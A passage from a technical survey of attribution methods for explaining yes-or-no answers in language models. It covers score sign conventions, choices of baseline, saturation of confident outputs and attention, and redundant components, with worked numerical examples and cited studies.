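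They recommend checking the two answers separately. Adding the same number to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the model's output unchanged, so a fall in the raw "yes" logit is meaningful only relative to something else, such as the average logit. Comparing log-probabilities instead avoids this problem.

More generally, Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that attribution scores for such models have no fixed meaning until one specifies the quantity explained, the output it belongs to, what stays constant, how the model generates text and which parts can receive credit. For example, two explanations of the same "yes" can differ simply because one explains a logit and the other a margin.

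### Can a component that supports "yes" score negative?

Cai and colleagues prove that it can, if the target is a probability. Their "weak positive contributor" raises the logit of a class but lowers the probability of that class, because it raises other logits more. Write c(yes) for what the component adds to the "yes" logit, and c(k) for what it adds to the logit of another class k. The component lowers the probability of "yes" when

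e^c(yes) < weighted average of e^c(k) over all the other classes

The weights are the probabilities of the other classes without the component, rescaled to add up to 1.

With two classes, "no" is the only other class, so the condition becomes c(yes) < c(no). The result therefore applies to yes-or-no decisions, but it is no longer surprising. A component that adds 1 to "yes" and 2 to "no" scores −1 on the margin and lowers the probability of "yes" among the two answers. The effect of removing a component always has the same sign on the margin as on this two-way probability, because the probability rises whenever the margin does.

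A component can raise the logit margin of "yes" over "no" while lowering the probability of "yes", if that probability covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the logits are 2 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 2 for "maybe", and no other token matters. If a component adds 1 to "yes", nothing to "no" and 3 to "maybe", the margin rises from 1 to 2, but the probability of "yes" falls from 0.42 to 0.12. The component's score is therefore positive if it measures the change in margin and negative if it measures the change in probability.

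### Subtracting the score for the wrong answer

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used this kind of contrast to look for neurons that support true answers. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to draw out false answers, and gave the model one correct and one incorrect option, marked A and B in random order. For each neuron, they computed an integrated gradients score for the probability of the correct letter and subtracted the score for the probability of the incorrect letter.

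The two scores can have four combinations of signs. The clearest candidate for a truth neuron raises the correct answer and lowers the incorrect one, and the reverse pattern rules a neuron out. If both scores are positive or both are negative, the neuron's net effect depends on which score is larger. The scores can share a sign only if the model has a third option, such as starting a sentence instead of giving a letter. If the two letters had all the probability between them, any gain for one would be an equal loss for the other, and the scores would be exact opposites.

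The random order has the same purpose as balanced labels in the example of B and T. A neuron that always favors the letter A sometimes helps the correct option and sometimes the incorrect one, so its average should be near zero. But Li and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, which weakens the design in two ways:

- The correct and predicted labels are the same on every remaining question. A neuron like T, which follows the truth, then has the same scores as a neuron like C, which strengthens whatever the model already prefers.
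- The letters may no longer be balanced. Suppose a model favors A, and is right 80% of the time when A is correct and 40% of the time when B is correct. The remaining questions have A as the correct answer twice as often as B, and a neuron that always adds 1 to A averages 0.33 towards "truth".

They then set the selected neurons to zero and retested the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 37 neurons cut accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 62.1%. The effect was much smaller in OLMo-2-7B, where zeroing 655 neurons lowered accuracy from 50.8% to 49.4%. Removing neurons that only strengthened an existing preference would change no answers, so the drop in Llama is evidence that some of these neurons do more than that. It is weaker evidence that they represent truth, because Li and colleagues observe that suppressing too many neurons damages a model's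 ability to follow instructions, which can also lower accuracy.

### Conventions that reverse the sign

Two studies can agree about a component's effect and still report opposite signs for its score. If a component supports "yes" and the gradient has the right sign, the common calculations give the following signs.

| Calculation | Sign |
|---|---|
| Removal effect (margin before − margin after) | + |
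| Ablation change (margin after − margin before) | − |
| Gradient-times-activation, margin as target | + |
| Gradient-times-activation, loss for the answer "yes" as target | − |
| Attribution patching into a "yes" run from a "no" run, donor − base | − |
| Attribution patching into a "no" run from a "yes" run, donor − base | + |

The score g · a estimates how much a component was helping, while −g · a estimates how zeroing the component would change the margin. Either convention is fine, but they are easy to confuse, and a reader who expects one and gets the other will think every component that supports "yes" opposes it.

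Using a loss does more than reverse the sign. A loss is a number that training tries to make small, so it falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses a logistic loss on the margin between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The same formula works for a margin towards the correct answer, which we can call c:

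gradient of the loss = −(probability of the wrong answer) × gradient of c

The minus sign reverses every score, and the probability of the wrong answer sets its weight. That probability is 0.12 when a model is right with c = 2 and 0.88 when it is wrong with c = −2, so the second question counts more than seven times as much. An average of loss-based scores therefore gives most of its weight to errors and close calls, and is not just minus the average of margin-based scores.

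Rescaling also changes how much each prompt's scores count in an average. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) compares each arithmetic prompt with a version that has the sign flipped. To average scores across prompts, the study rescales the model's preference to be 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one. This is reasonable if every prompt should count equally. But rescaling divides the scores by the difference in margin between the two prompts, so a difference of 0.5 doubles them and a difference of 10 divides them by ten. In a study of yes-or-no errors, the prompts with small differences could dominate the average.

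Changing a score's sign is least safe as a correction when the base and donor runs have been swapped. In the worked example, the first component was 1 in the "yes" run and 0 in the "no" run. Putting the 0 into the "yes" run leaves the margin unchanged, because the second component is enough to reach the cap by itself. Putting the 1 into the "no" run raises the margin from −1 to +1. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that one direction tests whether an activation is necessary to keep a behavior, while the other tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

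A study can prevent most of this confusion by stating its target and sign. Liu and colleagues, who had models classify diabetes risk, applied gradient-times-activation to the log-odds of "HIGH" against "LOW" and state that a positive score means a contribution towards "HIGH". This is a raw score, which doesn't depend on whether the patient had diabetes or on what the model answered. So a positive score supports a correct answer for a patient with diabetes and a false alarm for a patient without it.

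Liu and colleagues scored the model's representation of each token in the prompt and compared two versions of the prompt for the same patient. In Llama-3.1-70B, adding a statement that both kinds of error were equally bad moved the scores of several tokens, including "148" and "diabetes", from "HIGH" towards "LOW". The model's answers moved the same way. Across 768 patients, the statement lowered the log-odds of "HIGH" by a median of 1.125. They present the token scores as an illustration from one patient, not a statistical test, and they didn't patch the tokens to see whether the tokens caused the change.

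Their maps also show very little attribution in the last layer. The method guarantees this result, so it isn't evidence that the patient's details no longer mattered there. After the last layer, the model's output depends only on the final position, so the gradient at every other token is zero. At the final position, the rescaling before the unembedding makes the score for the whole residual vector zero too.

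A score's sign is relative to a baseline, even when its meaning is clearly stated. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for scoring the tokens in a prompt, defines positive and negative scores as support and opposition relative to a particular masked version of that prompt. With a different baseline, the same token could change from support to opposition.

### Verdict, word and position

A single "yes" combines a verdict, an answer word and that word's printed position. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these three in the answers of ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The study used 20 moral dilemmas and 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, across 1.35 million trials.

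In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. The researchers asked the model whether it approved of that course and, separately, whether it opposed it. A model that favors the course should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The basic measure is the share of answers favoring the course when the question uses "approve", minus the share when it uses "oppose". A consistent judgment gives 0, always answering "yes" gives +1, and always answering "no" gives −1.

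Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", so it answered "no" to almost everything. The study then reversed the order. Half the sum of the two scores is the effect of the word, −0.70 (towards "no"), and half the difference is the effect of position, −0.21 (towards the option printed last).

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased on the same test, with a total of −0.08 and a word effect of −0.03. But in a yes-or-no question, "yes" is both a word and the affirmative verdict, so a preference for the verdict can offset a dislike of the word. To separate the two, the study replaced the words with the letters A and B, and independently varied the question, the meaning of the letters and their printed order. Luna then showed a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.58. As reasoning effort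 increased, this preference fell to +0.32 and then +0.22, while the total barely changed (−0.07 and −0.09). The intervals are wide because each comparison uses at most 18 dilemmas.

The study measured only answers, not components, but the same design works for attribution scores. Suppose component V pushes by 1 towards approving of the action, component W pushes by 1 towards the word "yes", and component F pushes by 1 towards the option printed first. Their raw scores on four versions of one question would be:

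| Question | Printed first | V | W | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Do you approve? | no | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Do you oppose? | yes | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Do you oppose? | no | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In the top-row version alone, all three components have the same score. Averaged over all four versions, W scores 1 and the other two score 0. Reversing the signs on the "oppose" questions before averaging isolates V, and reversing them wherever "no" comes first isolates F. A component that pushed the model toward agreeing with the question, regardless of its content, would still have the same four scores as W. Separating those two requires using A and B as the answers, so that "yes" is no longer an option.

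## Which baseline should a score be measured against?

All three gradient-based scores compare a component's activation with a baseline, and changing the baseline can change a score from strongly negative to zero. In the worked example, integrated gradients gave the three components scores of 2, 2 and −2 with a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead the "no" run, with activations of 0, 0.5 and 2, the activations along the line to the actual values are t, 0.5 + 0.5t and 2. The first two sum to 0.5 + 1.5t, which reaches the cap at t = 1/3, so their gradient is 4 over the first third of the line and 0 after that, or 1.33 on average. Multiplying by the changes of 1 and 0.5 gives scores of about 1.33 and 0.67. The third component has the same value at both ends, so its score changes from −2 to 0.

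The third component has gone from counting against the answer to being irrelevant, and both results are correct. Without the component the margin would be 2 higher, but it doesn't help explain why the model answered "yes" to this question and "no" to the other one. Both sets of scores satisfy completeness, because the margin is −1 at both baselines and each set adds up to 2. The choice between them therefore depends on whether one wants to know how the component affects the margin or why the two answers differ.

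| Baseline | Question | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What if the component added nothing? | Nothing about the component |
| Dataset mean | How does its output here differ from its usual output? | Its average output |
| Many real inputs | How does this input differ from others, on average? | Whatever all the inputs share |
| Masked input | What does the content add to the bare prompt? | Instructions, format and answer options |
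| Matched input | Why "yes" here and "no" there? | Everything the two questions share |

### The lean that no component is charged with

Rearranging the completeness formula gives

m(input) = m(baseline) + sum of the scores

The scores explain only the second term. Suppose a model has a margin of +3 at the baseline and +2 on a question whose correct answer is "no". The scores then add up to −1, so on balance the components pushed towards the correct answer relative to the baseline. The false positive comes from the +3, which no component's score includes. Someone who listed the highest positive scores would probably still find a few, and might blame them for the error.

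Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, because the scores then divide up the output itself. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) follows the same rule for RoBERTa, a language model it uses to classify text. A yes-or-no margin of zero means even odds. But Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, point out that an object-detection model still outputs boxes and class scores when its input is an all-black image. They fix the baseline input first and use the model's output on it as the reference point. For a yes-or-no task, this means reporting m(baseline) next to the scores, which takes one forward pass.

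Searching for any baseline whose margin is zero is riskier. A strong push towards "yes" and an equally strong push towards "no" also give zero, and the scores would then be relative to that conflict. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a microscope picture altered slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. They therefore also want the baseline to contain no signal.

### Zero

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the part specific to the current input. Replacing the output with zero removes both parts, while replacing it with the mean removes only the input-specific part. So with a zero baseline, scores include any constant lean that a component produces. For example, a component that adds 1 to the margin on every question scores 1.

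Zero is a problematic baseline for an attention head because the head's output is almost never zero. Its attention weights always add up to 1, so it always reads from at least one token, and later layers have learned to work with its usual output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason. Researchers still use it, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) includes integrated gradients with a zero head output among the methods it compares.

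For a sparse-autoencoder feature, zero means "off". Few features are active at once, so zero is usually a feature's most common value. Setting one feature to zero removes its direction from the rebuilt vector, as on any input where the feature is inactive, and leaves the autoencoder's constant vector in place. A head has no separate constant, because its average output is mixed in with the rest of its output. The case for a zero baseline is weaker when many features are set to zero together. Integrated gradients over a whole layer of features starts from the constant vector alone, which is unlikely ever to occur when the model runs.

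Neurons are an intermediate case. In most of the models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), the average activation was so close to zero that using zero or the mean as the baseline made little difference, but this was not true of GPT-2.

When the inputs are words, the zero baseline replaces each word's embedding, the vector that represents it, with zeros. Working with much smaller networks in 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that no text corresponds to this baseline, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros can represent a complete lack of importance. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the method performs poorly on large language models. Gradients are large near the zero end of the path, where the inputs least resemble real text, so that part dominates the average. In one example, early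 tokens received most of the credit, which hid the contribution of "Columbia", the word that mattered most.

A zero baseline also gives an inactive component a score of 0, even if its inactivity affected the answer, because the score is the average gradient multiplied by the difference between the activation and the baseline. Suppose a feature normally detects negation and pushes towards "no", but fails to activate on a negated question, and the model wrongly answers "yes". With a zero baseline, the feature scores 0. If the baseline is instead the feature's activation of 5 on a similar question, and the average gradient is −0.5, the feature scores (0 − 5) × (−0.5) = +2.5, so its inactivity counts as support for "yes".

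A zero baseline therefore suits single features, for finding what an active feature added. For heads it is more of a fallback. The *reward-lens* library, for instance, suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair of texts is available, and warns that it produces activations unlike any the model normally has.

### An average, or many baselines?

Using the dataset mean as the baseline keeps a component's usual output and removes only what is specific to the current question. This avoids much of the damage that a zero baseline can do to an attention head, but the mean may be a value that no real input produces. For example, a feature that activates at 10 on 1% of inputs and is 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1.

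The mean also depends on the balance of the dataset. If a component's activation is 1 when "yes" is correct and 0 when "no" is correct, and "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions, its mean is 0.8. Its activation is then 0.2 above the baseline when "yes" is correct and 0.8 below it when "no" is correct, so the component looks four times as important in the second case. Using the midpoint between the mean for "yes" questions and the mean for "no" questions, 0.5 here, removes this asymmetry.

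Expected gradients uses many baselines instead of one. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, introduced it partly because a black baseline image implies that black pixels are never important. They define the score as

score(i) = average, over baselines a′ drawn from the data, of the integrated gradients score(i) from a′

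To compute expected gradients, one repeatedly draws a random baseline and a random point on the line from it to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. The score is the average of these products. In a test on synthetic data, expected gradients beat ordinary integrated gradients on 17 of 18 measures, though often narrowly, such as 3.73 against 3.67.

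Completeness now means that the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baselines, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) states. This average output is not the same as the output at the average baseline, as the worked example shows. Suppose the dataset contains only the "yes" run and the "no" run, so the mean activations are 0.5, 0.75 and 2.

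| Baseline | Margin at baseline | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Mean of the two runs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each run in turn, scores averaged | 0 (average) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| "No" run | −1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

At the mean activations, the first two components sum to more than the cap, so the margin is 1, the same as on the question. Every score is zero, and the answer "yes" seems to have no source. Computing the scores against each real run and then averaging them avoids this problem, although the points along the lines are still artificial.

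*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticizes expected gradients for giving every baseline the same weight, even those that have little to do with the input. Questions about geography, for example, may be poor baselines for a question about diabetes. For a yes-or-no question, one can restrict the baselines to similar questions, half answered yes and half answered no.

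### Masked inputs

A masked prompt hides the content of a question but keeps the instructions and the answer options. Its margin, m(baseline), is informative on its own because it measures how strongly the model favors one answer without the question's content. It is difficult to find a mask that the model treats as missing information.

Some models learn a baseline in training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position. The model's mask token comes to represent "no information at this position", so it makes a natural baseline. Models that generate text one token at a time, as most chatbots do, have no such token, and they never learn to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the embedding of a single space in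 *AxBench* (2025). A substitute may not be neutral, since a model could answer "no" simply because the prompt gives it nothing to affirm.

An older test shows how much this choice can matter. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained two-way text classifiers on data in which they had planted made-up tokens that determined the label. One token was enough in the simplest version, while in the others the label depended on two tokens appearing together or on their order. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with planted tokens, while models trained without them got only 50%, so the researchers knew which tokens had decided the answer. A good attribution method should rank those tokens highest.

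They described eight set-ups of integrated gradients, one for each combination of target (logit or probability), baseline (zero or mask) and number of steps (100 or 1,000). They also reported results for a padding baseline. With the logit as the target, the table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, for short film reviews scored with BERT, a language model trained with masked tokens.

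| Baseline | One planted token | Two tokens, order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Mask token | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Padding token | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Using ten times as many steps made little difference. With logits, the mask did at least as well as zero on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. With probabilities and 1,000 steps, it did worse on five of the nine, so the ranking of baselines depended on the target. For BERT, the best method was to rank tokens by the length of their gradient, which requires no baseline and found at least 87% of the planted tokens in every case. This test is one of the few comparisons of baselines in which the right answer was known, but it scored input tokens in small classifiers, so the numbers may not carry over to heads or features in current models.

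### A matched input with the opposite answer

With a matched baseline, each component takes a value that it really had on another question. *MIB* cites this as a reason to prefer such replacements to noise or constants. Anything that has the same effect on both questions drops out, including a fixed lean. Write the margin as a lean b plus a part s that depends on the question. For questions x and x′,

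m(x) − m(x′) = (b + s(x)) − (b + s(x′)) = s(x) − s(x′)

Suppose the margin is +5 for "Is the Colosseum in Rome?" and −1 for "Is the Louvre in Rome?". If the content of the two questions shifts the margin by equal amounts in opposite directions, the lean is half the sum of the margins, +2, and the content contributes +3 to the first margin and −3 to the second. With the second question as the baseline, the scores for the first add up to 6, which excludes the lean because it is the same in both margins and cancels.

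This is well suited to studying how a model tells the two questions apart, but it can hide the cause of an error. If the lean were +4, the margins would be +7 and +1, and the model would wrongly say the Louvre is in Rome. The difference would still be 6, and if the lean is purely additive, every component's score would be the same as when the model got both questions right.

To study a false positive, one therefore has to decide whether "opposite answer" means the opposite correct answer or the opposite answer from the model. A partner question with the opposite correct answer may also get a "yes" from the model, as here. A similar question that the model correctly answers with "no" is often more useful, because the scores then explain why the model answered "yes" this time. Existing datasets may not help. One part of *MIB*, for instance, discards every example where the model answers either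 member of a pair incorrectly.

The pair also has to be ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of altering a prompt's key words: adding random noise to their embeddings, and replacing them with similar words, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

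A second experiment suggests why the methods disagree. GPT-2 small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", using heads that copy the name they attend to. On normal sentences, these heads gave the correct name 58% of their attention. Swapping the names moved the attention to the other name. Adding noise split the attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. The noise disrupted the mechanism instead of giving it a different input. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

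The result also depends on which word is replaced. In the same task, changing the second mention of "John" missed most of the name-copying heads, while changing the first two names found nearly all of them. Changing either the building or the city could make the answer to the Colosseum question "no", but the two changes might identify different components.

The main limitation is that suitable pairs can be hard to find. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that pairs are feasible to construct for templated tasks but much harder for natural text or multi-step reasoning. For example, there may be no obvious way to change a two-page patient record from high risk to low risk by editing a few words.

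### Computing a baseline

If no natural partner exists, an algorithm can construct one. *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) starts with the input to be explained and a reference input from another class. It changes the original input in small steps, each following the gradient that brings the model's internal representation closer to that of the reference. The end point becomes the baseline, and the steps become the path for integrated gradients. Both depend on the model and the particular input, unlike a black-image baseline and a straight-line path.

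The result is a counterfactual that differs from the input mainly where the model is sensitive to change. In an image of a Doberman, a black baseline gives no credit to the dog's black fur, while this method highlights the dog's body. But people also tune inputs with gradients to make images that fool a network, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using such images as baselines. Aiming for the representation of a real input reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In text, the search also moves word embeddings to points that correspond to no word.

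Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compute a constant for each component instead. They distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can harm a model. "Deletion" removes information that the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination they have never met. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they choose the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original ones on average:

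a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between the altered and the original outputs

No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Drawing replacements at random gives an average of the losses for different constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson search for the best constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

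On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation was damage from the replacement. The ranking of components under optimal ablation also agreed more closely with the ranking from matched inputs, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for mean ablation.

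The method has two weaknesses for yes-or-no decisions. If 80% of the answers are "yes", the constant that works best on average may favor "yes". And if a component pushes every question towards "yes" by the same amount, the best constant is the component's usual output, so the score misses its contribution to the model's lean towards "yes".

### One standard baseline or several?

A shared baseline makes results comparable. *MIB* fixes the partner of every example because the partner largely defines the task. If each study chose its own partners, two methods could score differently just because they were tested on different tasks. A researcher could also try several baselines and publish the one that gave the cleanest results.

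But a test favors attribution methods whose baseline resembles its own. *MIB* tests circuits by replacing all activations outside them with activations from matched inputs. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, attribution patching with matched inputs had an error of 0.03, against 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. *MIB* describes this advantage as expected, because the baseline resembles the test. A second test used a model trained to contain a known circuit and measured whether the right connections ranked highest. On this test, where higher scores are better, matched inputs scored 0.73, slightly below means (0.78) and optimal constants (0.77).

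The best evidence for using several baselines comes from outside language models. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) studied a simulation of the fruit fly's visual system with 604 types of connection, few enough to replace each one and measure the exact effect. When the replacement was a mean from other stimuli, attribution patching with that same baseline correlated with the exact effects at 0.87, while scores designed for a zero baseline correlated at only 0.13. Yet both were good at ranking the 20 most important connections above the rest (0.97 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect). The sizes of the scores were meaningful only for their own baseline, but the scores still gave a rough shortlist under a different one. Even so, only about six connections were in the exact top 20 under all three of zero, mean and matched replacement.

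Zhuo and Ge observe that there is no consensus on the best baseline, and *FRInGe* (2026) notes that different baselines can give qualitatively different explanations. For errors in yes-or-no decisions, a sensible compromise is to choose a matched input as the main baseline before seeing any scores, report the margin for that baseline, and add a second baseline that can reveal a constant push towards one answer. For sparse-autoencoder features, the second baseline can be zero. A feature that scores high against zero but not at all against the matched input may be pushing the model towards "yes" on both questions, as a component behind a general lean towards "yes" would.

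## What goes wrong when the model is confident or a component is saturated, and can it be corrected?

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a gradient describes only small changes, so it can mislead wherever a model responds differently to large ones. "Saturation" can refer to three separate problems. The model may be so confident that its probabilities barely move, an attention head may already put nearly all its weight on one token, or a component may be redundant because another one does the same work. Scoring the margin instead of the probabilities avoids the first problem, and a better estimate can fix the second. When a component is redundant, even a correct estimate can mislead.

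### Confident answers

Write p for the probability of "yes" when "yes" and "no" are the only answers considered. By the chain rule,

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of m

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the log-probability of the correct label, the factor is 1 minus that label's probability, which is the weight a logistic loss puts on each question. The table gives the size of the factor for several targets, where "confident" means that the model's answer has a probability of 0.99.

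| Target | Confident and right | Even odds | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the correct label | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability of the correct label | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Log-probability of the predicted label | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The case in the third row is the one that could mislead a study of errors. A component that adds 1 to the margin towards the correct answer on every question would score 99 times higher on confident errors than on confident correct answers. A search for components with larger scores on errors would therefore pick out almost any component that affects the answer.

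Within a single question, the same factor multiplies every component's gradient, so it doesn't change the ranking by gradient-times-activation or attribution patching. The harm comes from comparing or averaging scores across questions. Integrated gradients is an exception because p, and therefore the factor, changes along the path, which can alter the ranking even within one question.

The same factor of 1 − p causes trouble when researchers trace a model's answers back to its training documents by comparing gradients. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models made-up facts, so the researchers knew which documents had supplied each answer. In one hard setting, a simple method using the log-probability loss found only 1% of the right documents. Switching to the log-odds, which removes the factor, raised this to 35%. Also counting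 only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised it to 100%. The log-probability loss had given almost no weight to tokens that the model predicted confidently, and those were often the ones that stated the fact.

Lerma and Lucas (2023) give a reason to use probabilities anyway in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* Two networks can give identical probabilities for every input near a given one and still have very different gradients for a single logit. This happens if the logits of one network all contain an extra term that the softmax cancels. It is a good reason not to explain the "yes" logit alone, but the margin also cancels the extra term and avoids the vanishing gradients of probabilities. Lerma and Lucas also suggest that methods prone to vanishing gradients may do better with logits.

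Large effects are also hard to estimate from the gradient of a probability. At p = 0.99 the margin is about 4.6. If removing a component lowers the margin by 6, p falls by 0.79 to 0.20, but the gradient of p gives an estimated drop of only 0.06. For small effects the choice of target matters much less. When Zhang and Wang scored single neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, the first-order estimate had an average error of 39% for a logit difference and 41% for both the probability and the log-probability.

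Even the margin can saturate in some models. Gemma-2 passes each final logit x through the function 30·tanh(x/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. A raw logit of 42 comes out as 26.6, and raising it by one unit adds only about 0.2. Logits this large are typical in Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), *Whose Effect Is It?*, where the median raw logit of the two answers, measured halfway between the two runs, was 1.4 times the cap. Removing only the cap reduced the typical error of a gradient-based estimate from about 6% of the true effect to 3%, close to that of other large models.

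### Saturated attention

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from. The dot product of the query with each key gives that position's score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors at those positions.

Kramár and colleagues note that if only one key changes, the softmax becomes a logistic curve in that key's score. This is the same curve that turns a margin into a probability, so the numbers above carry over. Suppose the head gives a token a weight of 0.99, and swapping in the donor run's key would lower that token's score by 6. The weight would fall by 0.79, to 0.20, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.06. A swap that redirects most of the head's attention therefore looks negligible.

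Starting from the other run, where the weight is 0.20, gives the opposite error. The curve is steep there, and the gradient predicts that raising the score by 6 will raise the weight by 0.95, but the true rise is 0.79. Attribution patching can therefore miss the effect or exaggerate it, depending on which run is used as the base.

Kramár and colleagues compared the estimated and true ranks of queries, keys and other parts of attention heads in Pythia-12B. Many of the parts that attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. The problem also affects scores for heads, neurons and features, because their outputs feed into the queries and keys of later heads.

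### Redundant components

In the worked example, the margin is 4·min(1, a1 + a2) − a3 − 1, and either of the first two components is enough to reach the cap alone. Attribution patching gave every component a score of zero with the "yes" run as the base. If the "no" run is the base instead, the activations are 0, 0.5 and 2, so a1 + a2 is 0.5, which is below the cap, and the gradients for the first two components are both 4. Multiplying by the changes in activation, 1 and 0.5, gives scores of 4 and 2.

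Both exact effects are 2. Putting the first component's "yes" value into the "no" run raises the margin from −1 to 1. Raising a2 from 0.5 to 1 does the same, because it brings the sum to 1.

| Component | "Yes" run as base: estimate | Exact | "No" run as base: estimate | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of 4 is wrong because the gradient doesn't reflect the cap that a1 will reach halfway. The zeros on the left are correct for replacing either component alone, because the other still reaches the cap. But replacing both at once lowers the margin from 1 to −1. Exact patching of single components would also fail to show this drop, so a more accurate estimate doesn't help. One has to replace the components as a group, or use a method that moves them together. Integrated gradients moves them together, and with the "no" run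 as the baseline it gave them scores of 1.33 and 0.67.

If two components can each produce a false positive on their own, someone who tests components one at a time might conclude that nothing in the model is responsible for it.

### Effects that cancel

A component can also have a small score because its direct effect and its effects through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the margin and its effects through later layers subtract 0.9, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the later layers' effect by 10%, the estimate subtracts 0.99 and gives a total of 0.01, which is ten times too small. This can happen without any saturation. Slight curvature is enough, because a small percentage error in one of the two large effects can be large relative to their small total.

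Kramár and colleagues looked for cancellation by dividing the size of each component's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. Three badly underestimated neurons had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit cancellation well, because a direct effect can be several times the total only if other effects offset most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

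### Flat stretches in integrated gradients

The flat part of the path can dominate the result of integrated gradients, even though the method is meant to solve saturation by including the part where the output is still changing. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, split the path for three image classifiers at the point where the output had made 90% of its total change. In Inception-v3, the output reached that point after an average of only 28% of the path. The scores from the remaining, nearly flat stretch were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the steep stretch, compared with about 1.7 to 1.8 times in the other two networks.

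This is possible because the output stays flat as long as the contributions cancel, even if individual gradients aren't zero. If the flat stretch gives one pixel +5 and another −5, the two add nothing to the total, as completeness allows, but both pixels look important. The scores from the flat stretch were noisy and only weakly resembled those from the steep one (cosine similarity 0.26 in Inception-v3, where 1 means the same pattern). The complete scores resembled the flat stretch (0.88) more than the steep one (0.63).

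The proposed remedy, Split IG, keeps only the steep part of the path. The scores then add up to 90% of the change in output. In a test that removed the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels and compared the effects, Split IG did better than ordinary integrated gradients in all three networks (0.284 against 0.249 in Inception-v3). It adds little computation, since ordinary integrated gradients already runs the network at every point on the path.

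The problem arises only when several components move together. If one neuron moves alone, a flat margin means its gradient is zero, because no other component's effect can offset it. For scores over a whole layer, plotting the margin along the path first is worthwhile. Using the probability as the target would shrink the flat part's contribution to the score if p were close to 1 there, but not if the output had levelled off at, for example, 0.6.

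### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues combined two repairs to attribution patching under the name AtP*. The repair for saturated attention recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. For a query, it works as follows:

1. Save the queries from the donor run, and the keys and attention weights from the base run.
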